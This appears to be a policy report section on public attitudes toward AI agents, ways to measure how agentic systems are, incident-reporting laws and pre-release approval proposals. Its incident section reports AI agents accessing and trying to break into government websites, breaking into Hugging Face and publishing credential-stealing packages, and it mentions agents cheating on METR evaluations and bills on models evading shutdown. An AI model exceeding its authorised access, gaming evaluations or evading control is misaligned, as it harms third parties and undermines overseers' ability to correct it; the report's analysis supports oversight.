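American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. In Ipsos's 32-country survey for 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

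Using AI more doesn't seem to make people less worried about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports what Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes the same combination within the United States, where use of AI has increased while opinions of it have worsened.

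The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, asks people around the world about agents through its Global Dialogues. These run on Remesh, an online platform where participants type their answers and react to other people's. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round about how far people would trust agents and which trade-offs they would accept. One such trade-off is between oversight and effort, since a person who checks everything an agent does saves less time by using it. The project also wanted to find the limits of delegation. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives examples of agents that make bookings, transfer money or negotiate, where acting for a person starts to become acting as that person.

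The project links how much oversight people want to whom they trust. In Asia, trust in AI companies is relatively high, though only 31.9%, and trust in government is lower. In Europe the pattern is reversed. If this pattern is right, the same safeguard could reassure people in one country if a ministry runs it and people in another if a company does.

Online dialogues are good at collecting reasons, but less good at measuring how many people hold them. They reach people who have internet access, spare time and a willingness to take part, and a well-phrased answer can win more support than a clumsy one with the same content. The organisers choose the opening questions and decide which of thousands of comments to report. Regional averages also can't show what an individual wants, so a figure for Asia won't reveal that a particular Indian distrusts AI companies.

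### Stanford's forum on AI agents

The most direct evidence about agents comes from the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* names six companies as partners: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants received briefing materials, discussed them online in small groups, and questioned experts in live sessions.

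Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During discussion, they became open to higher-risk uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents adapted to their culture, as long as the agent learned a user's norms by asking rather than guessing from location or language. Participants in two earlier forums on chatbots and agents, which involved 1,500 people from six countries, were similarly open to many uses as long as they were properly informed, according to Tech Policy Press.

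Stanford's and Meta's summaries contain no percentages from before or after the discussion. "Openness" to higher-risk uses could therefore mean a bare majority or nearly everyone, and the discussion could have changed many minds or very few. This is a serious gap because the main thing a deliberative poll adds to an ordinary one is a measure of how opinions change between the two surveys.

The sample size allows an estimate of the margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 0.98/√*n*, or 4.4 percentage points for 503 people. Real margins are usually wider because pollsters give some answers extra weight to make the sample match the population. AP-NORC's published margin, for example, is 2.9 points, while the formula gives 2.1. If the forum's sample needed a similar correction, its margin would be about 6 points.

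The summaries also omit the number of participants from each country. If the split were even, the margin of error for each country would be about 6 points before any correction and 8.5 after it. The split matters because Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and more nervousness in North America. Averaging the answers of enthusiastic Indians and wary Americans could produce a moderate position that neither group holds, and each government answers only to its own public.

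Sampling error is a smaller concern than who wrote the questions. Several outside groups vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, academics from two Indian institutions, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which also advised the forum. Reviewers can catch a slanted fact more easily than a missing question. According to Meta, the guiding questions were what people should use agents for and where users find them most valuable. Both presuppose that people will use agents, and the second addresses participants as customers. Neither clearly covers people affected by someone else's agent, such as a tenant whose landlord uses one to set the rent.

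The organisers were open about the forum's commercial purpose. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the launch announcement, promised that the forum would "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents. The companies therefore had good reason to want honest answers, since flattering ones could lead them to build products that don't sell, but much less reason to ask whether some agents should exist at all. The participants could only advise, whereas some citizens' assemblies have a formal role in the decision.

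Stanford has announced a 2026 round with more companies and a wider range of topics. We would learn more about democratic control from it if the lab published each country's figures from before and after discussion, and if participants also considered agents that other people use on them.

The lab had come closer to that in October 2025, with a deliberation on Colorado's AI law. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI, so the results don't apply directly to agents built on language models. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covered work, health care, housing and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and deploy such systems. Participants therefore had to think about the people affected by these systems as well as the people who use them.

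The design was also stronger in that Stanford compared the 202 national participants with a control group of 273 people, and the 52 from Colorado with a control group of 67. This helps separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of that month's news. But the groups were small. Where opinion is evenly divided, the national participants would have to differ from their control group by about 9 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the Colorado participants by about 18. A state legislature that wanted guidance from its own residents would need a much larger sample.

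### A public that wants slower AI and accepts agents

The polls and the forum can both be right, because they cover different things. People who answer "too fast" are judging the pace at which companies develop AI in general, while people who want approval before a payment are setting a condition on what one product may do. Someone can want Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and still want an agent that plans a holiday, as long as it asks before paying for the flights.

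This complicates the idea that democratic control would make systems less agentic. Final approval reduces only directness of impact, one of the four traits that Chan and colleagues use to define agency. An agent could take a vague request, pursue it for a week through hundreds of interdependent decisions, and ask for approval once at the end. That would meet the forum's example of a safeguard, although the person might have little idea what they were approving.

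Safeguards could even strengthen the commercial incentive to make products more agentic. In the model with invented figures, a safeguard that reassures wary buyers raises *b*, the new value a company can charge for. If the safeguard also lowers *h*, the harm to outsiders, society may be better off too. Democratic control would then have given people what they wanted without limiting agency. Whether that is a failure depends on whether agency is bad in itself or only because of the harm it does, and most people in these surveys seem to care about the harm.

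Still, a legal requirement to ask customers for approval would stop companies from competing to save them time by removing that step. AP-NORC's finding on human control suggests that such a requirement would be popular, although respondents may have taken "human control" to mean anything from a confirmation button to the power to shut a system down.

Sales of agents don't show conclusively what the public wants either. A worker who would prefer a world with fewer agents may use one anyway because colleagues do, and refusing alone would put that worker at a disadvantage without slowing the spread of agents. This would help explain how use and worry can rise together. Voting lets people choose a rule for everyone at once, instead of each deciding what to buy based on what everyone else is doing.

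A survey meant to guide such a rule would have to be much more specific than the existing ones. It would describe particular agents, including how long each works, how much it decides for itself and when it asks for permission, and what the respondent would lose if they were restricted. It would also vary who bears the risk. A pollster could describe the same rent-setting agent to two random groups, ask one to answer as landlords and the other as tenants, and compare the answers.

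## Measuring how agentic systems are and making companies report it

Nobody could enforce a ban on "too agentic" systems unless the law defined how to identify them. A company needs to know whether its product will be legal before it spends money building it. An inspector needs to be able to check the company's answer, and a court needs a measurement to compare with the legal limit.

Regulators could measure how agentic a system is by the length of the tasks it can finish, its place on a scale of autonomy, records of how often people approve or interrupt it, or the amount of computing power used to train it. Each measure covers at best some of the four traits of agency, and a company could stay under a limit on any one measure without making its product much less agentic.

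### Time horizon

A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates it from more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

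The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Let *h* be the 50% horizon and let *β* describe how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR (2026), the horizon at success rate *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

If *β* is set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. Any legal limit would therefore have to specify a success rate, and the right rate depends on what legislators are worried about. A hospital buying an agent wants one that almost never fails. For break-ins, a rate of 50% or even lower makes more sense, because an agent that fails half the time can often try again.

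An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and it is easy to confuse with how long the agent works on its own. The 30 hours Anthropic's model spent on Fermat's Last Theorem is a running time, not a time horizon. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so one with a 12-hour horizon may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 12.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that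 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If a bill took eighteen months to get from first draft to enforcement, the best systems would, at that rate, have horizons 32 times as long as when its drafters chose the limit. A legislature would need to let a regulator revise the limit, or base it on something other than hours.

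The measurements are also too imprecise for a strict limit. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate, so a court could not say whether that model was above or below a limit of 24 hours. One reason is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, and the November update added longer tasks. Cheating adds to the problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's finding that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

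The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a system measured at 12 hours could have a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The trend also needs careful reading, because multiplying the horizon by the same amount does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated horizons for 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

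Horizons may also be far shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the METR-style numbers from a different index of capability. But METR also says that agents do worse on messier work than on its own tasks, which have clear success criteria that a program can check. A company could reasonably ask whether the law referred to the horizon on such tasks or in ordinary work.

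Time horizon captures long-term planning better than it captures the other three traits. The tasks let the agent choose its method, so the measure also reflects some ability to work without detailed instructions. It doesn't measure directness of impact, since an agent's horizon in a test environment is the same whether or not the finished product will ask permission before it acts.

A company could get around an eight-hour limit by dividing a long project among several agents, giving each a piece that would take a person seven hours. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split up, so splitting a project might produce worse results, but customers would still get an agentic product. A company could also avoid measurement altogether, because METR decides which models to test, and its list of models without a published horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A legal limit would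 need a testing body that is required to cover every product.

### Autonomy levels and approval records

Autonomy scales describe how a person and a system divide the work. The best-known example is the scale for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation at level 0 to a car that never needs a driver at level 5. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), based on the user's role:

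1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
3. Consultant: the agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it needs permission or gets stuck.
5. Observer: the agent works alone while the user watches.

A scale like this mostly measures directness of impact. It also partly reflects underspecification, because an observer gives fewer instructions than an operator. But it doesn't separate autonomy from agency. For example, the factory robot that Chan and colleagues did not count as agentic would be at level 5.

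Claude Code has very different ratings under the two measures. When it runs on Claude Opus 4.6, the model's time horizon is about 12 hours. In its standard setting, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs most commands, which makes the user an approver and puts it at about level 4. If the user switches these requests off, the user becomes an observer and Claude Code moves to level 5, but the time horizon is still about 12 hours. An eight-hour limit would forbid both settings, while a ban on level 5 would forbid only the second. The measures can also disagree in the other direction, since a weak model allowed to send emails unchecked might have a horizon of minutes and still be at level 5.

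A company could comply with a ban on level 5 by shipping its product with approvals switched on and a button to switch them off, so a regulator would want to know how people actually use the agent. Anthropic published some usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that some of them stop checking each step in advance and watch for trouble instead, so approval data alone could understate how much control they keep.

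Approval records measure directness of impact in real use, which laboratory tests and product descriptions can't do. They are also easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, including five payments. If it asks permission to open 50 harmless files but makes the payments without asking, its record shows approval for half of its actions. A useful report would count payments, deletions and messages to outsiders separately. It still couldn't show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the request.

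### Training compute as a stand-in

The main laws on frontier developers use training compute to decide which models they cover. This is practical because a company can estimate compute before training begins, and the figure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be, and more capable models usually make better agents, but it measures none of the four traits.

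A company can remove a product's approval steps without additional training, or train a smaller model with better methods. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, predicts that models below the American threshold will soon overtake today's best models.

All these measures cover goal-directedness less well than any other trait. An evaluator could test for it by blocking the obvious route to a goal and recording whether the agent stops, asks, or looks for another route.

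Since no single number is enough, a regulator would do better to require a profile of each product, covering its time horizon, its standard approval settings, the share of consequential actions that people approve, the outside tools it can use, and its behaviour when blocked. The law could then apply stricter rules to certain combinations, such as a horizon of more than a day in a product that makes payments without approval. Those rules would exempt a system that plans for a week but needs approval for every action, as well as an agent that plans for a minute and acts without any approval. The second exemption would be a problem if the agent set rents, so some sectors would need a separate limit on unapproved actions. A profile is harder to manipulate than a single score, but it costs more to compile and gives companies more to dispute.

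### What developers must report in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier developers requires a profile like this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on a different approach, in which a company writes and publishes a framework for managing severe risks. The table draws on METR's (2026) summary of these laws.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training compute that triggers it | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
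|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours |

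The three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework and follow it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. LawAI points out that these quarterly summaries only have to cover assessments the developer chose to make, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

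New York's law is similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. The state is still building the office that will receive them, which made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The public will not see much of what companies send in, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)), and California publishes only an annual aggregate.

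In Europe, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done. Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Before selling a covered model in the EU, a signatory sends the European AI Office a report describing the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation and explaining why its risks are acceptable. The signatory publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

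The American laws partly cover agency in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Lack of human oversight is close to what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. But the definition applies only to disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company could sell an agent that sets thousands of rents without human approval and not have to report it.

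European law comes closer. An annex to the AI Act lists a model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use among the criteria for extending the rules to models below the compute threshold. Under the code of practice, signatories should also consider capabilities such as autonomous operation and long-horizon planning as sources of risk. Neither document sets a unit for measuring these properties or a limit on them, so two companies could describe equally agentic systems in ways nobody could compare.

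### The OpenAI agents on government websites

An incident involving OpenAI tested these reporting rules in September 2026. On 25 September, the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached private data or changed anything. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the activity took place over the summer without the company's knowledge.

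Accounts differ on who discovered the agents' activities. OpenAI credited a continuing review of its models' behaviour. Transluce, an independent research lab, said it came across data on the open web with new details about the activities and alerted OpenAI. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) credits Transluce outright. Both versions could be partly true, since Transluce said its details concerned some agents already identified. No public body made the discovery in either version.

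Transluce also found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, date the attempt to 17 June and say they told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The agents had apparently been looking up school statistics. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

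SB 53 was in force all summer but would probably not have required a report. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require physical harm or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped either, because it applies to much the same incidents.

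The European rules are less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed break-in that exposed no private data would be hard to fit into that category. LawAI also doubts whether the Act covers models never placed on the European market. This matters because OpenAI's chief executive said the company's review concerned agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation, before any customer is involved. Customers' approval records would not have included such activity either.

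At least one company has interpreted the European duty narrowly. OpenAI told the AI Office about a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

LawAI proposes that California require companies to report near misses and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not it does harm. The attempt on the Department of Education would probably have been reportable under those rules. But the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a reporting law alone gives companies a reason not to look. The more important proposal is therefore a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

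A deadline would have made more difference in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal in June. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If OpenAI had been required to warn the government within 72 hours, it would have done so at least a week sooner.

Wider reporting has drawbacks. A small office could miss the one serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones, and companies may fear that every report will be used against them. LawAI suggests following aviation, where people who report an incident receive some protection from sanctions. That could make companies more honest, though people who have just learned of a break-in may object to protecting the company responsible. Publication can wait until the victim has fixed the weakness, but it shouldn't wait indefinitely if voters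 are to judge how well the government is controlling AI companies.

### Where the information comes from

Much of the information a regulator needs exists only inside the company. Developers hold the approval records, know how much compute they used, and can test models that outsiders have never seen. They also choose what to publish. Naam could calculate his ratios for OpenAI and Google because both had released internal figures, but he found no comparable detail from Anthropic. Requiring companies by law to report in a standard form would solve that problem, although the regulator would still need a way to check the numbers. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

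Employees may know about a problem before there is an incident to report. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff warned management, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. SB 53 protects California employees who tell the authorities that their employer has broken the law. It also protects staff responsible for managing risk who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who merely thinks the monitoring is poor can't be sure that either protection applies. Illinois's law may go further, because one provision doesn't restrict whom a whistleblower may tell and so may cover disclosure to the press.

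Outside evaluators can look for problems before anyone complains if they get good access. The code of practice recommends at least twenty working days with a model before release. It also says evaluators may need information about the model's training data and a version with most of its safeguards removed. Evaluators with only the finished product would find it hard to learn how agents behave during training, which is where OpenAI was looking for its problem.

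Even with extensive access, an evaluator may be unable to tell the public what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR had secured the right to say that it had made redactions at Anthropic's request and to describe the important ones, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A public evaluator could also show the full evidence to a regulator or a parliamentary committee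 in confidence.

Today the company usually chooses who evaluates it. Signatories of the European code choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's promise to give outsiders the same access as employees is voluntary. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result, but the developer still picks the firm and can choose a different one for the next audit. The audit covers only whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Under the accord that companies signed at the White House in September, audit reports go to each company's own board.

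*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes two alternatives. A bill from the US representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign the testers, and a plan commissioned by California's governor would have state-licensed auditors continuously supervise the largest developers. Assigned testers would be more independent, since a licensed auditor may still depend on the company for repeat business. But the government would need people who understand the systems, and the existing federal testing centre has a very small budget. The FDA spends $2.1 billion on drug oversight, about 200 times the centre's roughly $10 million a year. The centre's tests are also voluntary and secret.

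Companies could pay for the evaluators without choosing them. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and a state could use a similar fee to pay auditors it appoints.

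## Requiring permission before release

Once a government can measure how agentic a product is, it can also refuse to let a company sell that product. Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a public body permits it. Chan and colleagues borrowed the idea from the lawyer Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017).

Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate for regulating complex algorithms. He proposed a specialist federal regulator that would classify algorithms by their design and potential for harm. It would keep the dangerous ones off the market until their makers had shown through testing that they were safe and effective, and it could restrict how people used them afterwards. Companies can normally sell a product until someone shows that it is dangerous, but under this proposal they would have to produce the evidence first, at their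 own expense.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that pays a business's bills. A process modelled on the one for medicines would have five steps:

1. Application. The company describes the product, its purpose, the tools it can use and the points at which it asks a person for permission.
2. Evidence. The company tests the product according to a plan that it agreed with the regulator beforehand, so that it can't choose the tests after seeing the results. The tests might measure how often the agent pays a forged invoice and what it does when a bank refuses a payment.
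3. Review. The regulator's staff check the data, repeat some tests and consult outside experts. They then approve the product, refuse it or ask for more evidence.
4. Conditions. The approval covers a stated use. The regulator might let the agent make payments of up to $5,000 alone and require a person's signature for anything larger.
5. Withdrawal. The company keeps reporting problems after release, and the regulator can tighten the conditions or end the approval.

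Attaching conditions to permission is the most direct way to make a product less agentic, because the regulator can require human approval for some actions without rejecting the whole product. Withdrawing permission works if the agent runs on the company's own servers, where the company can switch it off for everyone. For downloadable models, the regulator's control depends almost entirely on the decision before release.

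### Building what the regulator will allow

Approval regulation can change what companies build long before they apply, because developing a frontier model is expensive and a company that expects a refusal has little reason to spend the money.

The model with invented figures gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. A company in that model takes in 14 for each unit of agency and pays *a*²/2 to develop a product at level *a*. Left alone, it chooses level 14 and earns 98, before subtracting whatever its rival takes from it. Now suppose a regulator always approves products up to level 8 and approves more agentic ones with probability *p*. A company that stops at 8 earns 80. One that aims higher pays for development whether or not it gets permission, so it can expect to earn

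14*pa* − *a*²/2

This is highest at *a* = 14*p*, where it equals 98*p*². That exceeds 80 only if *p* is above about 0.9, so a company that saw a one-in-five chance of refusal would settle for level 8.

So the regulator might not have to refuse many products, as long as companies could predict which ones it would refuse. An unpredictable regulator would also discourage harmless products. If every product had a 50% chance of approval, however restrained it was, the company would choose level 7 and expect to earn 24.5. Its product would be less agentic, but only because developing any product had become less worthwhile.

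The effect also depends on what the regulator tests for. If it rejects only models that could help someone make a biological weapon, companies have a strong reason to remove that ability but no new reason to keep a confirmation step before payments.

Recent American policy has been closer to the unpredictable kind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Other developers learned little from the episode about how to design a model that the government wouldn't restrict.

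There is also a voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government examine their models' cyber capabilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to *AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in a letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026). This matters for incentives because developers can't work toward standards they don't know.

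### Bans by sector

Chan and colleagues suggested a simpler rule that would ban systems above an agency threshold from particular sectors. A hospital, for example, could not use an agent above the threshold however well it performed in tests. The ban requires no application or review and would be cheaper to run than an approval system, but it would treat an agent that prescribes drugs the same as one that watches overnight for dangerous drug combinations. A legislature could soften the ban by letting companies apply for exceptions.

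A sector ban reduces the reward for agency by closing part of the market to systems above a threshold. If the threshold is level 8 and the closed sectors would provide more than about a tenth of a company's revenue, the company earns more by staying at level 8 and selling everywhere than by going higher and losing those sectors. The arithmetic is the same as for the risk of refusal.

If the law bans AI systems from acting without approval in hospitals, a company could sell hospitals a version that asks for approval and, at little extra cost, sell other customers a version that doesn't. The ban would still protect patients, which may be reason enough to have it, but the company's main product would be as agentic as before.

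The threshold would also need careful drafting, because a limit on directness of impact alone would outlaw implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart without human approval, and power-grid relays, which disconnect a faulty line faster than a person could react. A threshold that combined several traits of agency would permit both, since neither makes long-term plans or chooses its own method. A ban would cover an agent that sets rents only if legislators added housing to the five sectors that Chan and colleagues named.

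### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to inspect or stop frontier models. In the table, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Mark Warner's July bill is the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The details of the FRONTIER Act come from its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

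| Proposal | What triggers it | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Senate | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department tests models, and developers that don't cooperate may not release theirs | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
| Warner's July bill, Senate | Capabilities that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, health or safety | The National Security Agency (NSA) gets the model 21 days before release | Text dates from July 2026 |
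| Warner's September bill, Senate | New models from frontier developers | An AI Safety Board sets enforceable standards and gets access 45 days before release | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, Senate | The most advanced capabilities | The government can block the release of a model judged unsafe | Talks had stalled by 29 September 2026 |
| Kennedy's bill, Senate | Developers' AI systems | Developers must build in a shutdown mechanism | Planned for introduction on 16 September 2026 |
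| FRONTIER Act, House | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger developers | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Specified incidents, such as attempts to evade shutdown | The Homeland Security Secretary can order a model slowed or shut down | Unveiled in 2026 |

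The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in a testing program and hand over what the department requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. A model could do badly on every test and still go on sale. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as keeping models off the market until they met safety criteria, but the text contains no such criteria. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a research institute worried about catastrophic AI risk, more accurately describes the bill as a requirement to disclose information.

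Still, the bill could lead to real approval regulation. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The bill is also unusually clearly connected to agency, because it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in pursuit of broad objectives, and its testing program would assess how close systems were to superintelligence. In September 2026 the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

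Warner's July bill would also let a company release a model whatever the testers found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that release would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests. A company that failed to give access would be liable for at least $100,000 for each day it sold the model without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", although it would first have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day would be only about half a percent of Anthropic's recent daily revenue, though fines under either bill could exceed the minimum.

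Warner's September bill would go further because its standards would be enforceable. A board that could set technical standards for developers might, for example, require agents to ask before making payments. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would also need safety plans and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was at imminent risk. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their value.

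On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against rushing legislation.

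The objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Cruz had a point about haste, since the bill didn't yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it. But his own alternative was not moving either. He had been working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court and that the negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the day of Warner's attempt that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told them any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election.

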